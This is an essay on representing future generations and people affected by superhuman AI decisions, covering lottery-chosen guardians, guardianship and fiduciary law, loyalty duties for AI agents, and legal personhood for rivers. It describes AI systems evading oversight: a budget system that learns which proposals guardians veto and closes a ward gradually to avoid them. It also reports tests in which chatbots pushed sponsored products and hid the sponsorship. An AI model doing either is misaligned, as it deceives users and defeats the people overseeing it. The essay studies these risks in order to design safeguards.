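Read thinks future people need a veto, and proposes giving it to a new third house of the British parliament, made up of about a dozen citizens drawn by lot, like a jury. Everyone on the electoral register would be eligible unless they opted out. Those chosen would have about a year to decide whether to serve and to train for the job, and would then sit for a single term of five to eight years.

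The guardians wouldn't have to read every bill, because a small share of the upper house could flag the important ones. They would call experts, deliberate mostly in public and publish their reasons. They could veto all or part of a bill that threatened future people's basic needs, and force a review of an existing law. Read also suggests optional powers, such as introducing bills and reviewing major administrative decisions. The Supreme Court could stop the guardians from exceeding their remit or breaking procedure, but couldn't overrule them just because it disagreed. A government whose bill was vetoed could amend it and try again.

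Read prefers a lottery because an election would bring back party pressure, and because nobody has a special claim to speak for the unborn. He admits he can't predict whether the guardians would veto new roads. That unpredictability is an advantage over Dobson's scheme, which gives the decision to people whose views on roads are fairly easy to guess.

The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Office for Future Generations* (2015) objects even to the name "guardian", which it describes as highly paternalistic and often authoritarian in its overtones. It compares guardians who stand above the democratic process to Iran's Supreme Leader. Read's guardians are much milder, since they are ordinary citizens who serve briefly and have a narrow remit, but voters could not remove them. Read says they would ultimately answer to posterity, but that judgment would come long after they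 had retired.

### The Future Design experiments

All these proposals assume that people told to speak for someone absent will do so, and that others will listen. Researchers in Japan have tested this in a programme called Future Design. In its best-known experiment, reported in *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues divided 180 students into groups of three and arranged the groups in 12 chains of five, with each group standing for a generation.

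Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and divide the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Option A reduced both of the next group's sums by 900 yen, while option B left them unchanged. Each later group's choice affected the next group in the same way. If the first four groups all took option A, the most the fifth could get was zero.

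In seven of the chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that came later. That person's pay still came out of the current group's money. Option B, the sustainable one, was chosen by 21 of 35 groups (60%) with such a representative and 7 of 25 (28%) without one.

The representatives seem to have influenced the people around them. In their groups, 54% of the other members ended up favouring option B, compared with 28% in the ordinary groups. Their discussions also lasted almost six minutes on average, compared with three and a half. The students completed a questionnaire to identify those who were "prosocial", meaning that they tend to care about equal and mutually good outcomes. The difference was greatest where cooperation was least likely, in groups with at least one student who was not prosocial. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative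 chose option B, and none of the nine without one did.

But of the 33 representatives whose final opinion the researchers could identify, ten deserted the people they were supposed to speak for and favoured option A. They stood to gain money from it, and the later groups could not hold them to account.

Kamijo and colleagues mention other reasons for caution. The Japanese students may have wanted to please the professors running the experiment, and they could see the "future generations" sitting in the waiting room. A representative is also much harder to ignore in a group of three than in a parliament. Each group saw its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard and inherited the consequences, so the 60 decisions were not independent, although the main test assumes they were. In the first four positions, 19 of 28 groups with a representative chose option B, against 4 of 20 groups without one.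 In the last position, groups with a representative chose it less often (2 of 7, against 3 of 5), but these numbers are too small to show whether the effect was wearing off.

Later studies mostly point the same way. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) found that people who imagined themselves in the next generation before making their own choice were more likely to choose sustainably. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 950 people in Taiwan. A randomly chosen half described life in 2050 and were then told that they represented future generations. They were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer a carbon tax to no tax. Their answers cost them nothing, though, and thinking about the climate in 2050 might have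 had the same effect without the role. The paper also cites a study in Bangladesh, where the method worked in the countryside but had little effect in cities, and another study in which it didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

The programme has also moved into local government. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) reports on an early trial in a Japanese municipality. In such exercises, some residents play the future generation and negotiate a plan for the area with residents who speak for the present. Residents can probably agree on a plan more easily than on who should lose a service to pay for it.

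The experiments are decent evidence that a designated representative can change a small group's discussion and often its decision. They are much weaker evidence for reserved seats, since a parliament has parties and whips. They also don't test Read's veto, because the representatives could only persuade.

### Authority and the status quo

Future people have not authorised any of these representatives and can't hold them to account. Ekeli concedes this and regards it as unavoidable, but he argues that people whose lives a decision seriously affects should have a say in it or be represented. If they can't appoint anyone, he thinks an imperfect spokesperson is better than none. He adds that under his own rule, the legislators who demand a delay are elected in the ordinary way, and a majority makes the final decision.

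This reply is convincing for a voice or a short delay, but less so for a veto. A person who only speaks needs hardly any authority, because the others can still disagree. But blocking an elected parliament's decision takes a lot of authority, and being chosen by lottery doesn't obviously provide it.

Vetoes also favour whatever already exists. A guardian could stop a new coal mine but could also stop a flood barrier, and couldn't close a mine that was already open. Read's optional power to introduce bills would help. Tremmel's design for a German Future Council, summarised in *Research Highlights*, goes further. The council could introduce bills but not block them, so Germany wouldn't gain another body that can stop legislation. Ekeli answers that a delay prevents only hasty action. That is true of most bills, but if a bill is urgent, waiting several years for an election may do as much damage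 as rejecting it.

### Blocking decisions nobody understands

The woman in the health-budget case can vote, so she doesn't need a proxy electorate. Residents of small towns could elect their own members to the health authority's board, and these members would have the authority that proxies for the unborn don't have. They could vote on the system's instructions, including the travel limit that an ombudsman could only recommend, but they couldn't vote on 5,000 decisions a day.

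Suppose a third of the regional assembly could also delay the closure of her maternity ward. They could make a prima facie case without understanding the budget, by pointing to the 50-minute drive to the next ward. The burden of proof would then fall on the health authority. Its only full answer would be the AI system's own analysis, which neither the assembly nor a court could evaluate. The court would therefore have to rule without judging this particular closure. The authority would lose almost every case if the court insisted on reasons it could follow, and win almost every case if the court accepted the system's good record as sufficient.

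Ekeli values delay mainly because it gives people time to gather information and think. But a year of study won't help much with reasoning that no human could follow. Delay would make more sense for new instructions or a new version of the system. Those changes are rare, and people could use the time to test the new version alongside the old one.

Read's reply to doubts about his guardians' competence also fails for superhuman AI decisions. He questions whether members of parliament could understand any subject that guardians with expert witnesses couldn't. They probably couldn't, but neither group understands these decisions, and nor do the experts.

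Suppose the system proposes 100 closures, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad, and each bad one does five times as much harm as a good one does good. If all of them go ahead, the region gains 90 and loses 50, a net benefit of 40. If the guardians can't tell good closures from bad ones and veto half at random, the gain and the loss are both halved, and the net benefit falls to 20. Random vetoes would help only if the closures did more harm than good on average, and in that case the guardians should veto all of them.

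The guardians wouldn't need to be very good judges to do better. If they caught half the bad closures and wrongly blocked a tenth of the good ones, the net benefit would rise to 56. They might manage this by acting on the kinds of faults an ombudsman's investigators could find. The estimate is generous, since it treats the closures as separate when each would affect the others. The system might also learn which proposals the guardians tend to block. If its instructions rewarded savings, it could cut one midwife at a time until the ward was too short-staffed to stay open, without proposing a closure for them to veto.

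Guardians with no useful warning signs would probably stop using the veto, because people would blame them if they kept the ward open and a baby died in another hospital that was short of midwives. If they let the ward close, they could say they had relied on the system.

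## Guardians, trustees and the duty of loyalty

Read's guardians could stop a law, but they would have no say in how any particular person lives. A guardian for an adult who has lost mental capacity may be able to sell his house, choose where he lives and consent to his medical treatment. She gets these powers only after a court finds that he can't decide for himself, and she owes him a fiduciary duty of loyalty and care. Trustees and solicitors owe the same kind of duty, often to people who can decide for themselves. Guardianship is a poor model for people who can't understand an AI system's decisions, but several recent proposals would extend fiduciary duty to AI.

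### From a finding of incapacity to court supervision

England and Wales use the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if she can't make a particular decision for herself at the time, and the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. She counts as unable to decide if she fails at any one of four things:

- understanding the information relevant to the decision;
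- retaining it;
- using or weighing it to reach a decision;
- communicating the decision.

The Act sets a low bar for each. The explanation can use simple language or pictures, she need only remember it for a short time, and she may communicate by any means. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* add that people lack capacity only for particular decisions, so someone may be able to choose her lunch but not to sell her house. According to the mental health charity Mind's guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, friends and family can assess her for everyday matters, while a doctor may have to do it for medical treatment.

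Most of these cases never reach a judge. A carer who takes reasonable steps to check capacity, and reasonably believes she is acting in the person's best interests, has the same legal protection as if the person had consented. For larger or disputed matters, the Court of Protection can make a single decision or appoint a deputy, the English equivalent of a guardian. Under the Act, the court should prefer the single decision, and keep any deputy's powers as narrow and brief as practicable. An official called the Public Guardian keeps a register of deputies, receives their reports and can send someone to visit the people they act for. The court can dismiss a deputy who exceeds her powers or acts against the person's best interests.

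Florida's process is more formal. The court appoints a lawyer for the adult and sends three examiners, at least one of them a doctor. The judge then holds a hearing and needs clear and convincing evidence of incapacity, whereas an English court only has to find it more likely than not. The judge removes specific rights. Some, such as the rights to sue and to choose a home, can pass to a guardian, but others, including the right to vote, can't pass to anyone. Every year the guardian must file a plan and, if she manages property, a set of accounts. The clerk of the court checks these, and the judge can remove a guardian who neglects her duties or wastes the person's money.

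### Deciding for someone and helping them decide

A guardian who uses substituted judgment decides as the person would have decided, while one who uses best interests decides by what would be good for the person. Suppose a devout Jehovah's Witness with advanced dementia needs a blood transfusion. Under substituted judgment, his guardian would refuse it because he would always have refused it himself. If best interests meant only his health, the guardian would accept it.

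English law uses a best-interests standard but defines it broadly. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, especially anything he wrote down while he had capacity, and the beliefs and values likely to influence him. She must also encourage him to take part and, where practical, consult the people who care for him. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a hospital sought permission to amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness, who would probably die soon without the operation. The judge found that the man lacked capacity, went to meet him, and refused permission, largely because the man so firmly opposed the operation.

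The American model law, the uniform guardianship act of 2017, requires a guardian to make the decision the person would have made, unless it would unreasonably harm them. This standard, called substituted judgment, often leads to the same decision as the best-interests standard when the guardian knows the person well. The two are most likely to differ when the guardian has to guess what the person would want, and even close relatives often guess a patient's wishes wrongly.

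In supported decision-making, a person makes his own decisions with help from people he chooses and trusts. They explain the options, help him compare them and tell others what he has decided. Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down's syndrome, wanted to live with two friends who employed her, but her mother and stepfather sought a guardianship that would have let them decide where she lived. In 2013 a judge made the friends her guardians for one year only, so that they could prepare her to make decisions with support. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, calls her the face of the third wave of guardianship reform.

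### Why incomprehension is not incapacity

If the pregnant woman in the health-budget case were asked to decide whether her town's maternity ward should close, she would fail the first part of the Act's test. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of closing the ward or keeping it open, and nobody can explain those to her, even in the simple terms the Act allows.

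She could retain a summary, but not reasoning that she never took in. She could weigh a 50-minute drive against shorter waits for a scan, but she could not weigh the rest of the budget. She could communicate a decision. Failing any one of the four questions is enough, so by those questions alone she would be unable to decide.

However, the Act also requires that an impairment of the mind or brain cause the inability to decide, and she has no such impairment. English courts enforce this requirement even when a person has a real impairment. In *PC v City of York Council* (2013), a woman with a learning disability wanted to live with her husband, who had served a prison sentence for sexual offences. A judge had found that she lacked the capacity to decide this. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because nobody had shown that her disability was the reason for any inability to decide.

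Without the impairment requirement, the woman's lawyer, her doctor and the judge would all lack capacity too, and no capable person would be left to appoint as her guardian. The requirement also stops a health authority from arguing that residents who can't follow its budget are unfit to challenge it. In any case, closing the ward was never her decision, and she can understand what she needs to know for the decisions she does have to make: where to give birth, whether to move closer to a hospital and whether to sue.

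English judges have an older power to protect adults who have capacity but are under someone else's coercion or undue influence. They mainly use it to free people to make their own choices. Even if it were stretched to cover people who rely on AI advice they can't check, it would be a weak basis for making their choices for them.

### What courts know about guardians

American courts are supposed to supervise a guardian for as long as the arrangement lasts, but most states can't easily count their guardianships. Teaster, Wood and colleagues reviewed nearly four decades of evidence for the US Department of Justice in *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*. Their best estimate, based on varying reports from selected states, is 1.3 million adult cases. In their survey, officials from at least 14 states said their courts could easily produce a total.

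The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* dates the estimate of 1.3 million to 2016. Researchers had calculated 1.5 million in 2011, and a press report in 1987 gave 300,000 to 400,000 elderly people. The methods behind these figures differ too much to establish a trend. Business Insider reported an estimate that courts oversee at least $50 billion belonging to adults in such arrangements.

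Nobody knows how common abuse by guardians is. Teaster and colleagues found that courts hear about it in four main ways: the guardian's own reports, complaints, adult protective services and visits. All four are unreliable. Guardians may not file their reports, courts may not fully review the ones they get, and most states have neither a formal complaints process nor a visiting programme. None of the state experts interviewed for the study could collect figures on confirmed abuse.

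AARP, the American organisation for older people, says in its policy statement *Adult Guardianship* that most guardians do their job properly. That may well be true, but the data are too poor to confirm it. Teaster and colleagues also cite a review of media reports which suggests that financial exploitation is more common under powers of attorney than under guardianship. People usually grant those powers without going to court, so weak supervision may still be better than none.

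One cause of the problem is the way courts work. Most cases end when the judge decides them, but a guardianship case only starts when the judge appoints a guardian, and some judges have an incentive to close cases quickly. Courts also lack staff and suitable software. Most of what they have to check is paperwork that a competent bookkeeper could follow, such as bank statements and care-home bills. A court that can't find time to read these is unlikely to supervise an AI system well, even if the system's records are clear.

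### The challenge from the UN disability convention

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention concluded that people should never lose legal capacity because they lack mental capacity, which is the ability to make decisions. It told governments to replace guardianship with supported decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, the committee says that others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. It rejects best interests as a standard for adults.

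The committee objected that assessors apply tests like England's in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that such tests work only if an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone else's mind.

Some governments read Article 12 differently. Australia and Canada declared that the convention allows one person to decide for another in some circumstances, with safeguards. In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and other mental health specialists argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the committee's approach could harm disabled people by undermining other rights, including the rights to health and life. The psychiatrist George Szmukler pointed out in 2019 that a person's will and preferences can conflict. A man who has always wanted to live may refuse all food during a psychotic episode, and the committee's formula doesn't settle which wish to follow.

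The critics are right about the hardest cases. When a patient is in a coma, his "supporters" are deciding for him, even if the law calls it support. Colombia abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2019, but its judges can still appoint supporters for people who have no way of expressing their wishes. The committee has a stronger case against laws that take away more rights than necessary, such as the right to vote, since it is hard to see how losing that right protects anybody.

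Dropping the impairment requirement and giving everyone the same four-part test might answer the charge of discrimination, but it would be a mistake once AI systems make decisions that no human can follow, because healthy adults would fail the test too. The committee's approach avoids this, since nobody would lose legal powers for failing to understand something. Supported decision-making would still be of limited use to the woman in the health-budget case. Human supporters could help her explain her priorities to the authority, but they couldn't explain the budget to her. An AI system acting for her might do better.

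### What a fiduciary owes

Unlike guardianship, an ordinary fiduciary duty takes no rights away from the person it protects. The duty of loyalty is very strict. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease on a market's profits for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the new lease and the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease.

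In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange explains that the duty is this strict because nobody can rely on conflicted judgment. A conflict of interest therefore breaches loyalty whether or not it causes harm. A trustee who puts the trust's money into her own business is in breach even if the business does well.

American agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, has more detailed rules. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that loyalty forbids an agent to profit from transactions made for the client, act for the other side, compete with the client, or use the client's property or secrets for anyone else's benefit. The agent must also keep accounts and disclose important facts, and has the burden of showing that the disclosure was sufficient.

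The duty of care requires competent, informed decisions. Lange thinks it includes a duty to find things out, so a fiduciary who could have learned of a danger and didn't is in breach even if her decisions turn out well. If a trustee fails badly, a court can replace her, and its main concern is the beneficiaries' welfare. A client can usually dismiss a solicitor without going to court.

Loyalty is the most useful of these duties to someone who can't judge the decisions. The pregnant woman can read in a contract that the company running the system keeps a tenth of the savings, and she can object to that without knowing whether closing the ward was wise. To show a lack of care, someone would usually have to assess the quality of the decision.

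### Proposals for loyal AI

The idea that AI should owe people loyalty predates today's chatbots. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) compared AI assistants to doctors, therapists and lawyers, who owe loyalty to the people they serve. More recent proposals mostly place the duty on AI companies. Kolt notes that the law usually deters disloyal agents with financial penalties, which won't necessarily deter an AI system.

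Lange gives the most detailed account of why companies would owe such a duty. Someone becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, explicitly or implicitly, to act in another person's interest when that person reasonably relies on it. A company makes this undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user and that invites her to confide in it over months. If the company also profits from keeping her talking, it has a conflict of interest. It must remove the conflict if it can, and otherwise keep it from influencing decisions, for instance by separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

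Lange also requires good faith, which limits the reasons for which a company may use its power. Suppose a company makes its assistant challenge users more often because it thinks this is good for them, even though it expects to lose money. Lange would object even if the company announced the change and gave its reasons, because users never authorised it to impose its own view of how they should live. The instructions companies give their models can cause similar problems. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that an agent may breach its loyalty to the user if secret company instructions conflict with the user's.

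*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) responds to two objections to a duty of loyalty for chatbots. The first is that a chatbot is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools such as hammers. Erickson replies that the company would owe the duty, and that hammers don't present themselves as advisers. The second objection is that the duty is impractical, and Erickson replies that doctors and lawyers manage to meet a similar one. This reply is weaker for superhuman systems, because other doctors can usually tell when a doctor has done badly, while people may be unable to judge a superhuman system's decisions.

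Some of these ideas have reached legislators. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) proposes making both developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries, and calls for action by Congress, federal regulators and technical standards bodies. In June, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) published a draft AI AGENT Act, under which agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty. Warner introduced it in July as S. 5051, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

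The bill mainly concerns shopping and similar online services. An analysis in Tech Policy Press describes a ban on "double agents", meaning assistants that really work for the platform, so Amazon would have to make Alexa act in the shopper's interests. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon* adds that providers would have to register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission and keep real-time records, much as a trustee must keep accounts.

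State legislators have shown less interest in loyalty as such. Public Citizen's June 2026 tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, has more than 80 entries, but only one, from North Carolina, is labeled a duty of loyalty. The bill would prohibit platforms from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*.

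Some consumer advocates prefer to treat chatbots as products. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would hold companies liable when a chatbot injures someone, much as a carmaker is liable for a faulty airbag. The model bill would also ban companies from using people's chats to target advertisements. A specific ban like this is easier to enforce than a general duty, because nobody has to decide whether an advertisement was in the user's interest. But a ban covers only the conflicts of interest that its drafters foresaw, while a duty of loyalty also covers others.

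### One system, many people

These proposals mostly protect the user, and in the health-budget case the user is the health authority. A perfectly loyal system would do what the authority wanted, even if the authority mainly wanted to save money. The pregnant woman did not choose the system and may never have used it. Lange's argument covers only people who engage with an AI system voluntarily, and leaves conflicts between users for later work. To help her, the law would have to make the region's residents the beneficiaries, and their interests conflict.

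*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes trust law's duty of impartiality, which applies when one fiduciary serves several people who want different things. She doesn't have to treat them equally, but she must not let self-interest or favouritism influence how she balances their interests.

Suppose closing a town's maternity ward would pay for a stroke unit in a larger town. The system forecasts that the closure will cause one death over ten years and that the stroke unit will prevent four. An impartial trustee could close the ward, or could keep it open because the town has already lost several other services. Closing it because the governing party has no seats in the town, or because the company running the system earns a bonus for cutting costs, would breach the duty of loyalty.

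The woman would therefore have a right to fair consideration, but not to a maternity ward. This right is worth having, but it gives her much less than a client gets from her own lawyer, who would normally refuse to represent the other town in the same dispute. The region has only one health budget, so whoever allocates it has to act for both towns.

### Finding a breach

The woman can't sue over a breach she never finds out about, and conflicts of interest can be hard to see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models, the newest from late 2025, as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. Given a choice between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than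 half the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In tests of disclosure, GPT-5.1 failed to mention the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

Customers can protect themselves from this bias quite easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that a short instruction from the user removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve, except for sponsored products that would harm the buyer. A table of flights is useful because anyone can compare two prices, but a table of the health system's forecasts would help the pregnant woman much less, because she couldn't tell whether they were right.

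Fiduciary law relies heavily on deterrence, which requires larger penalties when breaches are harder to detect. Suppose a company can make £10 million by secretly skewing the budget in its own favour. If it has a one-in-two chance of being caught, a penalty above £20 million makes the breach unprofitable on average. If the chance is one in 200, the penalty has to exceed £2 billion, which many companies couldn't pay.

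Kolt raises the possibility of presuming an AI agent disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. This would help when the reasoning is merely hidden. If no human could follow it, the court would face the same problem as one ruling on a delayed closure. Kolt also considers using other AI systems as monitors, but warns that they carry the same risks. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) similarly propose a "guardian model" to help keep AI that interprets brain signals loyal to its user, though someone would then have to check the guardian model.

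Lange proposes independent review by people who have no commercial ties to the company, can see its training data and monitoring systems, and can publish what they find. Like an ombudsman's investigators, they could find some faults, such as a bonus for cutting costs or the sale of patients' records, without understanding the budget. They would have a much harder time if the company had no conflict of interest but had built the system carelessly, so that it underestimated the risks of long drives to hospital. The pregnant woman would then have suffered a breach of the duty of care, but she might have no evidence of it beyond the closure itself.

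## Legal standing for rivers, forests and animals

Even without proof of carelessness, the pregnant woman could point to what happened after the maternity ward closed. Courts in environmental cases often rely on such evidence. A judge can find that a factory has poisoned a river without knowing how its managers reached their decisions, as long as somebody has standing to bring the case. Standing has been a major obstacle for rivers, forests and animals, and lawyers have spent half a century trying to get around it.

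### Stone's three conditions

Christopher Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, proposed that American law give rights to forests, rivers and other natural objects. He admitted that this sounded odd, but so had every earlier extension of rights, and companies and ships already had some. In his account, a thing has legal rights only if a public body will review actions that threaten it, and if three further conditions hold:

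- it can bring a legal action in its own name, through a lawyer or guardian;
- the court takes injury to the thing itself into account;
- the remedy goes to its benefit.

A polluted stream met none of the three conditions. Usually only a landowner downstream could sue, and many had little reason to. In one of Stone's examples, a polluter does $10,000 of damage a year to 100 landowners, so each loses $100, which is probably not worth a lawsuit. If landowners did sue, the court weighed their losses against the polluter's costs and ignored harm to the fish. The landowners kept any damages they won. Suppose the stream suffers $10,000 of damage a year but the landowners in court have lost only $3,000. A factory that would have to spend $5,000 on cleaner equipment will pay the $3,000 and keep polluting.

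Stone wanted courts to appoint guardians for natural objects, as they did for adults who couldn't manage their own affairs. An environmental group could apply to be a river's guardian, then inspect the river, sue polluters in its name and speak at hearings on water standards. Damages would go into a trust fund, which would pay for repairs and the guardian's costs.

The usual measure of damages would be the cost of restoring the river, such as dredging it and restocking it with fish. Stone accepted that restoration sometimes costs too much. He imagined a nuclear plant that saves a million homes $1 a year each but releases warm water that kills a rare kind of sea urchin. Cooling the water would cost as much as the plant saves, so its owner might instead pay to establish a colony of urchins somewhere else.

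Stone expected people to object that nobody can know what a river needs. He replied that he could tell from dry soil and yellow patches when his lawn needed water, and that this was easier than telling whether "the United States" wanted to appeal a court ruling. The reply is convincing for a lawn, but Stone conceded in a footnote that such judgments become less certain as the thing represented gets larger.

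Stone did not think it was enough for government departments to look after public land, because a department has several goals and several interest groups to satisfy. He had no reason to doubt that officials ran the Social Security system for his benefit, but he still wanted the right to challenge what they did to him. A patient who trusts a health authority could want the same right.

Stone was less confident about who would supervise the guardian. A river can't notice a guardian's misconduct the way an heir may notice a trustee spending her inheritance. He suggested that the attorney general, who already supervised charities, also supervise guardians.

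In the same year, the US Supreme Court held that the Sierra Club, a conservation group, had no standing to challenge a planned resort in California's Mineral King Valley. As the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor records, Justice William Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley should be able to sue for its own preservation.

### Named guardians for the Whanganui River

New Zealand has come closest to Stone's design, though it acted to settle claims that Māori along the Whanganui River had pursued for more than a century. Under the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, the river is a living whole from the mountains to the sea, and a legal person with rights and liabilities.

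Two guardians, who together form an office called Te Pou Tupua, act in the river's name. The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and the environment minister nominates the other. The two sides jointly appoint both guardians for renewable three-year terms. Both sides must also agree to remove a guardian, so a government that dislikes a guardian's objections can't dismiss her on its own.

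The guardians must act in the river's interests. They look after the parts of the riverbed that used to belong to the Crown, take part in planning cases and can ask government departments for technical advice. They publish an annual report, which a minister presents to Parliament, and the Auditor-General audits the office. They must also report to the local iwi. This partly solves Stone's problem of who watches the guardian, because the iwi regard the river as an ancestor and so have a strong reason to check the guardians' work.

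Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* lists the settlement's funding as NZ$80 million in redress, NZ$1 million to set up the legal framework and a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health. Projects compete for grants from the Crown's contribution to the fund. The guardians can't spend that contribution on running their office, but they can use the income it earns and money from other donors.

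The guardians' legal powers are modest. The Act doesn't change existing private property rights or anyone's rights to water. Officials whose decisions affect the river must consider its status and explain in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion. Stone worried that people who win a case for a stream would then trade away its interests. One provision addresses this risk by requiring the planning authority to consider a project's effects on the river even if the guardians agree to it.

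In January 2025, New Zealand's parliament also made the mountain Taranaki Maunga a legal person, as part of another settlement with Māori.

### Anyone may sue in Ecuador

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature in general, including the right to exist and to maintain its natural cycles. Any person or community can demand that public authorities respect these rights, without owning land nearby or waiting for a court to appoint a guardian.

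The best-known test concerned Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest of 6,400 hectares in the north-west. In 2017 the government granted two mining concessions there to the state mining company, ENAMI. It also approved the first phase of exploration under a permit meant for low-impact projects. The municipality of Cotacachi sued in November 2018, and a local judge dismissed the case eight days later as an administrative matter. On appeal, a provincial court ruled only that the government should have consulted people living nearby.

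The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021) applied the precautionary principle. The environment ministry and ENAMI had argued that there was no damage because exploration had barely begun. But under the constitution, the state must act when it is in doubt about an environmental impact, "even if there is no scientific evidence of damage". The possible damage has to be serious and irreversible, such as the extinction of a species, so a small or temporary risk isn't enough.

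According to Inside Climate News' *Ecuador’s High Court Affirms Constitutional Protections for the Rights of Nature*, seven judges supported the ruling, two abstained, and the government had to revoke the mining permits. R2HE Info's casebook entry, *Case No. 1149-19-JP/21 (Ecuador)*, adds that the court banned all extraction in the forest and held that nature's rights apply throughout the country, not just in protected areas.

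The Los Cedros case is a good argument for letting anyone sue on a forest's behalf. The national government had approved the mining, so a guardian chosen by a minister might never have brought the case. But whoever sues still has to pay for lawyers. The plaintiff in this case was a municipality that already had lawyers, and scientists who had studied the forest's orchids, bats and frogs were ready to help the court. A less famous forest might not have had such help.

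The right also depends on the constitution. In November 2025, Ecuador's voters rejected a plan to elect an assembly to write a new constitution, which could have removed nature's rights.

### Both methods in the Mar Menor

In September 2022, Spain gave legal personhood to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in Murcia, and its basin. The law began as a citizens' petition, after pollution, much of it from farm fertiliser, had repeatedly depleted the water's oxygen and killed huge numbers of fish. A committee of representatives, a monitoring commission and a scientific committee look after the lagoon's interests, and Article 6 lets any person or organisation sue in its name.

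The right-wing party Vox challenged the law, but Spain's constitutional court upheld it in November 2024 and described Article 6 as a kind of universal power of attorney. Five judges dissented because they thought the law left the new person's legal position undefined and created something with rights but no obligations.

The dissenters' objection to the lack of definition had some merit. The government didn't issue a decree to set up the three bodies until February 2025, more than two years after the law passed. The decree (BOE, 2025) places the bodies under the 2022 Act and whatever private law applies to them. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025) complained that the decree doesn't specify what type of legal entity they form or which civil law rules govern it. During the delay, Article 6 let people sue on the lagoon's behalf without waiting for its official representatives.

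### Stays, bans and refusals

On 20 March 2017, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. It appointed three officials to act for the rivers as parents act for a child. The state government appealed because its officials had no authority in the several other states the rivers run through, and because it feared that flood victims would sue the officials for damages. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling that July.

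Stone had foreseen that people might sue a river, and suggested paying them from its trust fund. The Ganges had no such fund. New Zealand's Act protects guardians from personal liability if they act in good faith, and leaves the Crown responsible for problems such as old contamination.

In 2014 toxic algae in Lake Erie left Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for about three days. Five years later the city's voters approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let residents sue on its behalf. A farm business challenged it the next day, and in 2020 a federal judge struck it down, mainly because it was too vague. A farmer could not tell, for example, how much fertiliser would violate the lake's right to flourish.

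Ohio's legislature has barred people from suing on behalf of nature in the state's courts. In 2020, Florida stopped local governments from granting legal rights to nature. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for animals, natural features and AI systems.

American courts have also refused to free elephants. In 2022 New York's highest court voted five to two against the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group that had sought habeas corpus for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Habeas corpus is the procedure that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but held that habeas corpus protects human liberty. It also worried about the consequences for farming and medical research. The dissenters pointed out that judges had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, whom the law treated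 as property. Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar case for five elephants in January 2025. An Argentine judge was more receptive in 2016 and ordered a zoo to send a chimpanzee called Cecilia to a sanctuary.

Ecuador's judges were applying a constitution that already gave rights to nature. The elephants' lawyers wanted judges to extend rights on their own authority, which is a much bigger request. Uttarakhand's judges had done that, and their ruling lasted less than four months.

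### Whether nature is better off

There is little good evidence on whether these rights improve environmental conditions. The cases are few and recent, and governments often take other measures at the same time. If the Whanganui gets cleaner, it will be hard to separate the effect of legal personhood from that of a NZ$30 million fund. Spain was also spending heavily on the Mar Menor before the new bodies existed.

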